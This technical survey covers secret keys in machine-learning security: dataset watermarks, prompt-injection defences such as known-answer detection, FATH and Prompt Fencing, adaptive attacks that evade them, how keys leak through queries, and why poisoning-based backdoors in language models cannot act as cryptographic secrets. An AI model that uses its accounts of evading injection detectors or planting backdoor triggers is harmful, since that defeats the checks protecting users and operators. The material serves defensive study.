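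Their alternative is an invented fact, told in different words each time. In their example, documents describe Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. The program picks these details at random from lists, so the unused details supply the null distribution. The documents passed all three filters. In a model with 160 million parameters, the mark became statistically significant with 256 documents, which were less than 0.1% of the training data.

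An invented fact also makes the test easier to run. Wei and colleagues' test requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal, but anyone can ask a chatbot where Heritage Pie comes from. However, people may believe the fact and repeat it elsewhere, and a model could then learn it without seeing the owner's documents.

Other methods hide the random choice in ordinary writing. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) rephrases a text several times and watermarks each version with a different key, so that the owner can publish one version and compare it with the others. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then look for those pairs in the text a model generates. They report p-values below 0.01 even when marked data made up less than 5%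 of the fine-tuning tokens.

None of these methods work for text that its owner published unmarked. The strongest evidence is then often a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a sound form of proof because a model would be very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. This kind of evidence needs no key, but it works only for text the model has memorised, and Wei and colleagues point out that most training text can't be recovered exactly.

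## Secret strings that guard language-model prompts

Hostile text can also mislead a language model after training, when the model reads it as input. Suppose a company asks a model to summarise job applications, and one CV contains an instruction in white type to rank that applicant first. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model was only meant to read. In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) credits Simon Willison with coining the term in 2022.

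*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where a malicious user types instructions into the prompt, from indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in outside material such as a web page or an email. Both work because the model receives its instructions and the untrusted text as one stream of tokens. The damage can be much worse if the model can send emails or move money.

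### Filters trained on known attacks

The usual unkeyed defence is a filter in front of the model. Developers collect ordinary prompts and known injections, then train a classifier to tell them apart. This filter is easy to install and stops many simple attacks.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for. "Please delete the old version of the file" is a normal request in an email to a colleague, but it becomes an injection if the user only asked a model for a summary of the email and the model deletes the file. A filter that is given only the email can't distinguish these cases.

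In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four filters with an automated search that revised each injection using the filter's verdict and confidence score. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Real attackers rarely see confidence scores, so they may do worse. But human contestants also produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

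Reported results are better for newer filters. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a trained detector that made almost no errors in tests with tools, and missed only slightly more attacks when its designers optimised injections against it. Designers may not try as hard to break their own filter as an attacker would. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for models that browse the web, includes an automated attacker that uses the model's response to rewrite each failed injection.

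### Asking a model to repeat a secret

Known-answer detection adds a key. The defender draws a random string k, such as DGDSGNH, and writes an instruction s_k that asks a model to repeat k once and ignore the text that follows. The untrusted text x comes next. In the notation of Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, with g as the model that does the checking, the defender raises an alarm if

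g(s_k ‖ x) ≠ k.

The model should still repeat the string when the text is ordinary. An injection tends to draw the model away from its task, so the string is missing from its output. If there is no alarm, the application passes x to a second model, which does the user's work. The string has to be secret because an attacker who knew it could supply the expected answer in advance. Seven random capital letters give about eight billion possible strings.

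*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method the most effective of the existing detectors, though it missed injections that didn't override the instruction to repeat the string. To reduce these misses, *DataSentinel* (2025) fine-tunes the checking model to be unusually easy to hijack. Training alternates between searching for injections that escape detection and adjusting the model to catch them while keeping false alarms low. The paper reported that the detector missed almost no attacks, even when some were optimised to evade it.

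The detector does much worse outside its own benchmark. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reproduced the detector's perfect score on that benchmark, but found that it missed 67% of injections in another collection and 49% in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that the detector flagged only 38.3% of attempts to extract a hidden prompt, which it was not designed to detect.

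Attackers who adapted to the defence did better still. Choudhary and colleagues reduced the detection rate of known-answer detection to as low as 1.5%, and Nasr and colleagues evaded DataSentinel in every case. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a 100% success rate on held-out tasks for attackers who did not know the key.

### Secret tags around instructions and answers

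*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses secret strings to sort a model's answers instead of raising an alarm. For each request, the application generates five new tags with HMAC. It puts the user's instruction between copies of the first tag and the outside text between copies of the second.

The application also adds a policy that tells the model to respond to every instruction it finds, and gives examples with and without injections. The model must put its reasoning inside the third tag, its answer to the user inside the fourth and its answers to any other instructions inside the fifth. An ordinary program then returns only the text inside the fourth tag. The model can therefore answer an injected instruction without harm, as long as it keeps that answer out of the fourth tag.

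Wang and colleagues tested FATH on 100 examples for each of three injected tasks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The combined attack merges several standard techniques, and the adaptive attacker knew the whole method except the tags.

| Model and injected task | No defence, combined attack | FATH, best of five standard attacks | FATH, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
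| Llama 3, return a link | 60 | 8 | 26 |
| Llama 3, answer another question | 98 | 4 | 34 |
| Llama 3, classify a text | 72 | 10 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, return a link | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, answer another question | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, classify a text | 84 | 2 | 0 |

The tags in the paper's example have eight hexadecimal digits, so a blind guess would be right about once in four billion attempts. The adaptive attacker still succeeded in roughly 30% of the tests on Llama 3, because the model wrote the correct tag around the wrong answer. The success rate on the other model was zero with the same kind of tag, so the difference probably reflects how reliably each model followed the policy.

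A second experiment on GPT-3.5 gives a rare measure of how much the secret contributed. The secret tags helped, but the policy, meaning the instructions to the model, helped more. The adaptive attacker succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the tags, depending on the task, and 34% to 56% of the time with the tags but without the policy.

FATH also stopped every attack on both models in a separate benchmark of 510 cases with simulated tools. An attack that used Llama 3's gradients also failed every time, although it succeeded 70% of the time against the undefended model. This failure is less reassuring because the gradient attack was probably poorly suited to the defence. It had full access to the model but did worse than the handwritten adaptive attack, although the two attacks had different goals.

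The defence made ordinary answers worse. Their average quality, scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-3.5, fell from 8.3 to 6.7 on Llama 3 and from 7.9 to 6.9 on GPT-3.5, the lowest score of any defence in the comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the program removes the model's reasoning. They also say that developers have to write the prompts by hand for each application, and that weaker models may not follow them well enough.

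### When the model reads the key and the attack together

In both defences, the model reads the secret string together with the attacker's text. Being unable to guess the string stops the attacker from writing text that has to contain it, such as a forged tag or an answer prepared in advance, but not text that changes what the model does with the string.

The checking model's output depends on both the untrusted text and the secret key, a string the model must repeat. The method relies on this, because harmless text has to pass under nearly every key. But a harmful text that leaves the model repeating the key also passes under nearly every key, and using a longer key or a fresh one for every check doesn't change that. A harmful text would be limited to one key in eight billion if the text alone determined the output, because each text would then produce one fixed output, which could match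 at most one key.

A message authentication code (MAC), such as the tag on a stored training record, avoids the problem because an ordinary program verifies it. The program treats the message only as numbers to hash, so if a file contains the words "accept this file", it hashes them like any others.

FATH generates its tags with HMAC but doesn't compute them from the answers they surround. The fourth tag is therefore equally valid around any answer, which makes it more like a password than a MAC. An attacker can succeed without forging the tag by getting the model to write it in the wrong place.

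Moving the key to another part of the model doesn't solve this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) observes, in a proof about backdoors, that a self-contained model computes its output only from its weights and input. Any key it uses must therefore be in one of the two. A key in the prompt sits beside the attacker's text. Putting the key in the weights keeps it out of sight but makes it hard to replace, and the untrusted text can still influence the computation that uses it.

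MELON, another defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, hides a task instead of a string. It runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a secret one to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes any of the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the outside text. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the defence and 95% when they had full knowledge of it, so keeping the method secret stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

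### Checks that stay outside the model

Prompt Fencing keeps the key away from the model. The application labels each part of a prompt with its type, such as instructions or data, and with how far to trust it. It then signs the text and label together with a private key. A gateway verifies the signatures and rejects the prompt if any fail. A job applicant can write a fake "trusted" label into a CV but can't sign it, so the gateway won't accept it, whatever else the CV says.

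But the guarantee ends at the gateway. The model still has to treat text with an untrusted label as data, and Peh acknowledges that current models have no built-in understanding of the labels. When Peh explained the labels in the prompt, successful attacks fell from 260 in 300 to none. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only two kinds of attack, and the signatures can't be what made the model obey the labels. An attacker who targets the model instead of tampering with the labels faces much the same defence as a set of written instructions.

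*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies cryptographic checks to whole workflows. Its authenticated prompts carry a verifiable record of where they came from. A hash chain protects the changing context: each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Rajagopalan and Rao, who designed the system, report 100% detection with no false positives on representative attacks from six categories. One of them works for a security company. A hash chain can show that a web page entered the context and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't make a hostile page safe.

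Code can also check a model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Five defences that relied on a model each suffered a near-total leak within 39 to 277 rounds, with ten attacks per round. A simple filter that blocked any response containing pieces of the prompt allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences.

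The zero is partly a result of the scoring. Deep and colleagues counted a leak when a response contained a secret or a long enough phrase from the prompt, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. If the model had disclosed a secret in an altered form, both the filter and the scorer could have missed it. The filter does have an advantage, because no prompt can stop it from making the comparison. But it is safest to keep passwords out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

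*Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a stricter design called Encrypted Prompt, which checks the model's actions. The application attaches a list of permissions and a public key to the user's request. The permissions can depend on circumstances, such as whether the user has entered a password in the past five minutes. When the model proposes an action, the server looks up the private key for those permissions and checks that it matches the public key. A mismatch suggests that someone has altered the permissions. If the keys match but the action exceeds the permissions, the server can refuse it or ask the user.

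In this design, an injection may fool the model completely without transferring any money. The key is needed only because the permissions are sent with the prompt. If the server stored the permissions itself, it could enforce the same limits without a secret.

CaMeL, a 2025 design that Peh summarises, also treats the model as untrusted. It processes trusted and untrusted data separately with two models, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies rules about how the application may use it. Peh says CaMeL has strong theoretical guarantees but requires major changes to an application and adds the expense of running more than one model.

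Limiting a model's actions doesn't make the information behind them correct. If a user asks a model to pay an invoice, the server can cap the amount, but the account number may have to come from the invoice. A supplier's digital signature would show that the number is the supplier's. Without a signature, the user has to confirm the number some other way, even if the model has followed its instructions.

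## How a key leaks, and how many answers it can survive

Attackers recovered the delimiters of KIDS, the mask of Anagram and most of AI-Guardian's secrets by sending inputs and studying the answers. Any answer that depends on the key can help an attacker rule out some candidate keys. The number of answers a defender can safely give depends on the kind of inputs the attacker sends.

### Two bounds on the attacker's chances

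Suppose a check wrongly accepts any given bad input under at most a fraction e of keys. This is the soundness condition with error e. The defender draws one key at random and keeps using it.

An attacker who submits only bad inputs, and stops when one gets through, receives the same answer every time until then. The answers therefore can't guide the attacker, who could write out the whole list of inputs in advance. Each input on the list passes for at most a fraction e of keys, so the chance that any of q inputs passes is at most

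q·e.

The bound holds for every such list, so it also holds for an attacker who chooses inputs by picking a list at random. If e is 2^−20, about one in a million, the probability that any of 1,000 tries succeeds is at most 0.1%.

Harmless inputs can tell the attacker much more. An ordinary web request with a nonsense word at the end does no damage, and the check might accept it or reject it, so the attacker can choose the next input according to the answer. After q yes-or-no answers, there are 2^q possible records of what the check answered. For each record the attacker has one final bad input ready, and each of those inputs passes for at most a fraction e of keys. The chance that the final input passes is therefore at most

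2^q·e.

If e is 2^−20, ten answers raise this bound to about 0.1%, as much as 1,000 attempts with bad inputs alone would. After 20 answers the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The worst case can happen. Suppose the key is 20 secret bits, and there are 20 harmless test inputs, each accepted exactly when the corresponding bit of the key is 1. Each bad input carries a 20-bit label and passes only if the label equals the key. Any given bad input passes for about one key in a million, but an attacker can learn the key by submitting the 20 harmless inputs, and then submit a bad input with the matching label, which passes.

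Answers that the attacker can predict give away much less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a bound for the case where surprises are rare. They write about hidden data instead of keys, but the counting is the same. If at most B of the q answers are alarms, the number of possible records falls from 2^q to

1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 + …,

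with one term for each possible number of alarms from 0 to B.

If a defender replaces the key at the second alarm, an attacker who has received 1,000 answers under one key can have seen at most one alarm. That leaves 1,001 possible records and an upper bound of about 0.1% on the final input's chance of success. If the defender waits for the third alarm, there are 500,501 possible records and the bound rises to 48%. Honest users set off alarms too, so a busy detector that replaced its key at every second alarm would need new keys constantly.

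### Why scores leak faster

A score can rule out more keys than a yes or a no because it can take more values. If a score has L possible values, the bound becomes L^q·e. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so if e is 2^−20, two such scores raise the bound to 96%.

In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) used scores to extract hidden labels from a contest on cervical cancer screening. Contestants submitted a probability for each of three classes for each of 512 images, and the website returned the log loss, which is the average over all images of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

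For example, with two images and three classes, a contestant can choose probabilities whose negative logarithms are 2, 1 and 0.70 for the first image and 8, 4 and 0.02 for the second. Each of the nine possible labellings then gives a different average. A score of 3 can only be (2 + 4)/2, so the first image belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2.

Whitehill used the same method on up to six images at a time and gave every untested image equal probabilities, so he knew its contribution to the score. After 98 submissions, at no more than five a day, he had all 512 labels and a perfect score. He ranked fourth of 848 contestants without training a classifier. He fell to 225th when the organisers scored everyone on a larger set that included images whose scores the website had never reported.

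The labels contain about 812 bits of information (512 × log₂ 3), so each score revealed more than eight bits on average. With yes-or-no answers, no method could guarantee recovering all the labels in fewer than 812 queries.

Language models also leak more when they return more than the answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacked seven models to extract hidden prompts, obtain harmful answers or recover text that the models had been trained to forget. The attacks took about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about 100 when the attacker also saw the model's scores for each token, and a few dozen with its full written reasoning. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leak per query.

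Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. They argue that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the average number of bits a reply reveals about the target. But if one reply reveals a yes-or-no secret with certainty, I is one bit and a single query is enough. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a minimum of ten.

A leak can also be dangerous even when it is small on average. A check that reveals its entire 20-bit key in 5% of cases, and nothing otherwise, leaks one bit on average. It lets the attacker in at least 5% of the time, whereas a single yes-or-no answer, which also leaks at most one bit, could only double the attacker's one-in-a-million chance of guessing the key. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the largest factor by which an answer can raise the probability of any particular secret.

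### Test sets that wear out

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a holdout set, labelled data that they keep out of training. The random choice of records works much like a key. For any model that the developers fix in advance, the accuracy on n holdout records differs from the true accuracy by τ or more with probability at most

2·exp(−2τ²n).

Few possible holdout sets would therefore make a particular poor model look good. But if the developers keep testing and adjusting models on the same holdout set, they gradually learn which models happen to score well on it, which can occur without any intent to cheat.

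Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin toss, and used half for training and half as a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both halves, then built a classifier that predicted each label by majority vote of the 500 kept features with the strongest training correlations. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new coin tosses.

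By the formula above, the probability that a useless classifier fixed in advance would score 63% on 10,000 records is below 10^−146. Even so, fewer than 500 yes-or-no answers are enough to raise the 2^q·e bound to 1, where it no longer rules anything out. The analyst checked 10,000 features against the holdout set.

Their remedy, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, answers most questions without revealing the holdout score. The analyst submits a quantity to measure, such as a new model's accuracy, and the program computes it on both the training data and the holdout set. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the holdout result with added noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. In the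 coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout's estimates were within about four percentage points of the truth.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But to answer 1,000 questions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the proof require about 1.7 million holdout records. Using a new holdout set of 530 records for each question would take only 530,000. For a million questions, Thresholdout needs fewer records, 2.8 million compared with 875 million for separate holdout sets. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings than the proof demands.

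*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient program with n records can guarantee accurate answers to much more than n³ questions when an analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that the data have enough features. The attacking analyst recovers one hidden record in each of about n rounds of n² questions. Once only a few records remain unknown, the analyst can easily find a question that the program answers inaccurately.

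Cryptography helps the attacker here, because the analyst encrypts parts of each question so that the program can evaluate the question only on the records it holds. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowers the limit to about n² questions, which matches the number that efficient methods can answer. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the same data is enough to answer exponentially many.

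Contest organisers have tried simpler protections. The Ladder, proposed by Blum and Hardt, reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best. In tests described in *The Ladder* (2015), with 4,000 hidden labels on the public leaderboard, it resisted an attack that defeats an ordinary leaderboard by combining lucky random guesses. But it reports a rounded score after every improvement, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that adds one feature at a time and keeps whichever caused the latest jump in the score.

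*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant can also defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, since a new account has no previous best. Query limits on any keyed check have the same weakness if an attacker can open as many accounts as needed.

### A hidden rule that a model learns from labels

A keyed rule may also leak because a model had to learn it. Masahiro Kaneko examines this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, where the attacker holds the secret, a rule V that decides which inputs make a backdoored model give the attacker's chosen response. Kaneko asks whether V could be like a cryptographic key, easy for its owner to use but impossible for anyone else to reconstruct.

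The answer is no if V enters the model only through training labels. Let S be a sample of m inputs, each with a label that states whether it satisfies V, and let Train(S) be the model that results from training on S. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the chosen response to input x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a classifier for V. If the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of inputs that satisfy the rule and fires on a fraction ε₀ of those that don't, h is wrong on at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. Training the backdoor and learning the rule are therefore the same computation. Anyone with another sample of the same size and kind can repeat it and expect the same accuracy.

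So an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples. Given as many labelled examples as the attacker used, a defender can learn any rule that the attacker can install.

The proof requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. The training method must be public, and nothing else in it, including its random choices, may depend on V. Kaneko also assumes that the defender can read the model's weights and its whole prompt, and that the model doesn't consult an outside service. The most demanding condition is that the defender has correctly labelled examples, including some that satisfy the hidden rule. Three further assumptions, about the size and tractability of the class of rules the defender searches, support a separate bound on the number of examples, but the argument from repeating the attacker's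 training doesn't depend on them.

The lemma comes close to restating what training does, but it implies that a longer secret key doesn't help. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. In the easy version, only one secret position counted, which allows 16 keys. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which allows 2^160 keys.

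The other rules in the table come from published attacks on language models. Each figure is the percentage of new inputs classified correctly, with equal weight on those that satisfy the rule and those that don't, so guessing scores 50. The training data contained 10,000 triggers. The first two rows give the range over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other rows give averages.

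| Hidden rule | Backdoored model | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94 | 85–93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51 | 48–51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86 | 84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79 | 80 |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90 | 88 |

The models with 16 secret weights classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised labels without learning the rule. The result shows what ordinary fine-tuning can learn, but a specialised algorithm might still solve a problem with only 16 weights.

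In another experiment, a backdoor fired only if an input contained all of k particular strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko compared the smallest samples the attacker and the defender needed to bring the error down to 5%. The two sizes were the same or one step apart on a scale from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps.

In that comparison, the defender had correct labels. When the defender had to find likely triggers by studying the backdoored model, learning rules with three to eight strings took about one step more data. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So in practice, finding inputs that satisfy the rule can be harder than learning the rule from them.

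### What this implies for a defender's key

Applying the lemma to defenders' keys is an inference, because Kaneko doesn't discuss them. Suppose a company labels 10,000 requests with a secret rule and trains a detector on those labels. An attacker who can obtain the correct labels for another 10,000 requests of the same kind can train an equally good copy. Anyone who can query the detector can get approximate labels from it. The detector's users could therefore gradually remove all of the secret rule's protection, however many bits the rule contains.

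The lemma doesn't show that a query limit just below the size of the training set is safe, because it gives a sufficient number of examples, and fewer may be enough. In Kaneko's experiment with one secret position, the models needed thousands of examples, but someone who knew the form of the rule could test all 16 positions against ten random examples and usually rule out all but the right one.

The lemma has some limits that favour the defender. A copy that is accurate on ordinary requests may be wrong about the unusual ones an attacker wants to send, and the detector's labels include its mistakes. The lemma also doesn't cover keys that select features or shuffle pixels, because such keys change the training procedure or the inputs instead of the labels.

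Nobody can learn a pseudorandom function (PRF) from examples, so a model can't learn one from labels either. A defender who wants a key that strong has to run the function in ordinary code outside the model or build it into the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who did the latter for backdoors.

### Leaks that need few queries or none

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer limit or monitor queries, because anyone can run the model offline and query it a billion times. A key built into the weights with cryptography can stay secret even after they are published, but an attacker can still try inputs until one passes. The same applies to a phone or car that contains the whole detector, since its owner can often copy the files.

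Insiders can learn a key without attacking the check. An engineer who trained a keyed detector may still know its key after leaving the company, and so may a contractor who maintained the server. A company can keep a message authentication key inside a hardware module that computes tags without showing the key to staff. Isolating a key this way is harder when it has shaped a model, because anyone who copies the model gets most of what the key determined.

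A key leaks more easily through logs. Training programs often record their random seeds so that others can reproduce the results, and if a program generated its key from a recorded seed, the log contains the key. An application that saves full prompts also saves any secret string inside them. Every log and backup needs the same protection as the key, unless the application uses a new string for each request.

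Response times can reveal information that the answers don't. Suppose a program compares a submitted 32-byte tag with the correct one and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the delays can find the tag one byte at a time, with at most 256 attempts per byte, so the whole tag takes at most 8,192 attempts instead of up to 2^256. Programmers avoid this by comparing every byte each time. A filter that runs a quick test before a slow one has a similar leak, because a fast rejection shows which test the input failed.

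When many customers share one key, the information leaked to each of them adds up. If 1,000 accounts each receive 20 answers from the same keyed detector, someone who controls them all has 20,000 answers about one key. A customer can also reverse-engineer a purchased copy and use what they learn against every other customer. For simple keys, a company can avoid sharing by deriving each customer's key from their name, using a pseudorandom function (PRF) with a master key. One customer's key then reveals nothing useful about another's. For keyed models, the company would have to train a separate model for each customer.

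A small effective key space limits the protection even before anything leaks. Suppose a key selects one of N versions of a check with equal probability, and each version accepts some bad input. A bad input that passes one version passes for at least 1/N of keys, so e can't be smaller than 1/N. Reducing e to 2^−20 therefore requires at least 2^20 versions, about a million, that behave differently.

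### Attacks that work for most keys

Having many versions isn't enough either, because they may share weaknesses. Since the procedure is public, an attacker can draw 100 keys, run the check with each, and adjust a bad input until it passes under nearly all of them. The attacker can then test it on 100 new keys, because an input can overfit a set of keys just as a model can overfit a holdout set. If it passes under 95 of the new keys, it will probably get past the real one on the first attempt. This search may take a lot of compute if each key requires a separately trained model, but the attacker can run it offline.

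*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for image classifiers called Expectation Over Transformation. It combines gradients over many random transformations, as the 30-key attack on shuffled pixels did.

Fixing the noise in randomised smoothing in advance makes it a persistent key. In one test, when the classifier took a vote over at least five noisy copies of the input, attackers who didn't know the noise did about as well as those who did, so keeping it secret added almost no protection.

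A defender can run this search before launching a check. The soundness error e is an upper bound on the fraction of keys under which any bad input passes, so a bad input that passes under 95% of keys shows that e is about 0.95 or higher. A search that finds no such input is weaker evidence that e is low, since a better attacker might still find one.

### Changing the key or renewing the randomness

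Key rotation means replacing a persistent key at regular intervals or after a set number of answers. If the new key is independent of the old one, the answers the attacker has already collected no longer help, and q goes back to zero. Replacing a hash table's key only requires the program to rehash its items. Stored records with authentication tags need new tags, unless the defender keeps the old key to verify the existing ones.

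Rotation is much harder when a model's training depends on the key. Suppose retraining takes eight hours and the detector answers 100 requests a second. Even with continuous retraining, each key has to last for nearly three million answers. The defender could train 50 models in advance and switch among them, but then e is at least 2% if each accepts some bad input. An attacker who recognises a returning model can also resume the earlier attempt against it. Rotation doesn't help against an input that passes under most keys.

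The defender can instead draw new randomness at every query, without retraining. If each draw is independent, old answers can't reveal the next one. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) proposed randomising a detector both during training and at each use. In experiments on intrusion detection and spam filtering, this made random forests, which combine many decision trees, harder to evade.

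The disadvantage is that the attacker can try again. If a classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p each time, it gets all N attempts right with probability p^N. For p = 0.9, that is about 12% after 20 attempts. With fixed randomness, the same image gets the same answer every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues call the advantage of repeated attempts the Nag Factor. They found that ordinary randomised smoothing became less accurate as an attacker resubmitted images, even with a vote over 100 noisy copies, while the fixed version did not.

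Lucas and colleagues also tested fixed noise in DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the original version classified 88% of images correctly. Accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns, and it matched the original with three. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the noise-removal step. The lower accuracy with one or two patterns may mean that varied noise protects the images, or only that it makes the attacker's gradients less reliable.

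Randomised smoothing is an important exception to the advice to avoid randomness where possible. It loses its robustness certificate if the noise is fixed, even if known attacks do no better against the fixed version.

Fresh randomness also protects much better when the defender can require several checks to pass. Four random audits like the one described earlier, each with its own new key, would all miss the 100 bad records only about 0.0005% of the time, so the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds is below 0.5%. But a classifier that rejected an image whenever two noisy copies of it got different labels would also reject many honest images.

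A classifier could derive its noise by applying a pseudorandom function to the image, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But an attacker can get new noise by changing one pixel by a single brightness step. A classifier that uses the same noise for every image will probably give the altered image the same answer as before.

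## Keyed and unkeyed defences compared

A secret key takes effort to guard, so a defender needs a good reason to use one. The usual argument for a key has four premises: an attacker must tailor the attack to the check, doing so requires the key, the key stays secret, and the keyed check still catches bad inputs. If all four are true, the attacker can do little more than guess what will pass the check.

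### The argument for a key, premise by premise

An attacker needs to tailor an attack to the check only if untailored attacks usually fail. A batch with flipped labels, for example, passes the secret polynomial test under every key, so the attacker doesn't need to know the key. The defender can avoid this problem by choosing a check with a proof of soundness, such as the random audit or the Miller–Rabin test. Trained detectors have no such proof, so the evidence that untailored attacks usually fail against them comes from the attacks researchers have tried so far.

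Even when an attack has to be fitted to the defence, the attacker may not need the key. One composite number passed the JavaScript library's primality test for all 168 possible bases, and images altered to fool a LoRA model with one key also fooled a model with another. Pseudorandom functions avoid this problem because their behaviour under one key gives no useful information about their behaviour under another. A keyed Bloom filter inherits this property, but trained models usually don't, because training pushes them towards the same correct labels whatever the key.

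The key may also leak, through the system's answers, its logs or its staff. Suppose it leaks completely with probability p, and otherwise the attacker learns nothing. If any bad input passes under at most a fraction e of keys, a single attempt succeeds with probability at most

p + (1 − p)e.

If e is one in a million and p is 2%, this is about 2%, and a longer key would not lower it. The defender would gain more by letting fewer people read the key, or by changing the key so that there is less time for it to leak.

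A key can make a check less accurate, for instance by switching off useful features. Suppose a public detector catches 95% of careless attacks and its keyed version catches 85%. The keyed version misses three times as many, so it is worth using only if enough attackers would otherwise have studied the public one. Some keys do not weaken the check. In a random audit, for example, a reviewer recognises a bad record equally well whichever records the key selects.

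Even if all four premises hold, a defender doesn't need a key when a public check already limits the damage enough.

### What the median guarantees

Suppose a defender wants to find a typical value for 1,000 numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. An attacker who can see all the numbers replaces the 50 smallest with one million each. This raises the mean to about 50,000, and larger replacements could raise it without limit.

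The attack moves the median from halfway between the 500th and 501st smallest values to halfway between the original 550th and 551st. About 55% of the normal distribution lies below that point, so the new median is about 0.13. The attacker can't raise it further with 50 replacements, because each one moves the middle of the list by at most one place. This limit holds even though the attacker knows the rule and all the data.

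Statisticians describe this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to move an estimate without limit. For 1,000 values, this is one value (0.1%) for the mean and 500 values (50%) for the median. The breakdown point does not measure how accurate an estimate remains when the attacker replaces a smaller share. Replacing 250 values can move the median to about 0.67, and replacing 400 can move it to about 1.28.

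When nobody attacks, the median's typical error on normally distributed data is about 25% larger than the mean's, so a defender who uses the median needs about 57% more data to get the same precision.

The robustness of some estimators depends on what the attacker knows. The median-of-means method divides the data into batches, averages each batch, and takes the median of the averages. With 100 publicly known batches of ten values, an attacker can move the result without limit by putting one huge value in each of 50 batches. If the defender assigns the values to batches at random after the attack, the 50 bad values affect about 40 batches on average, and the chance that they reach 50 different batches is about one in a million. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) analyses the reverse method, which averages the medians of the batches, and shows that it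 can tolerate outliers in most batches, unlike median-of-means.

### A secret audit of the same values

Suppose the 1,000 values are measurements. A technician can tell whether one is false by repeating it, but has time to repeat only 60. The attacker replaces each of the 50 smallest values with 3, which is high but not impossible, so nobody can spot the false ones by reading the list.

The audit misses all 50 false values with a probability of about 4% if a fresh key selects the 60 measurements, and every time if the attacker knows the selection in advance. The median stays at or below about 0.13 in both cases, but the defender cannot tell from it that anyone has tampered with the data.

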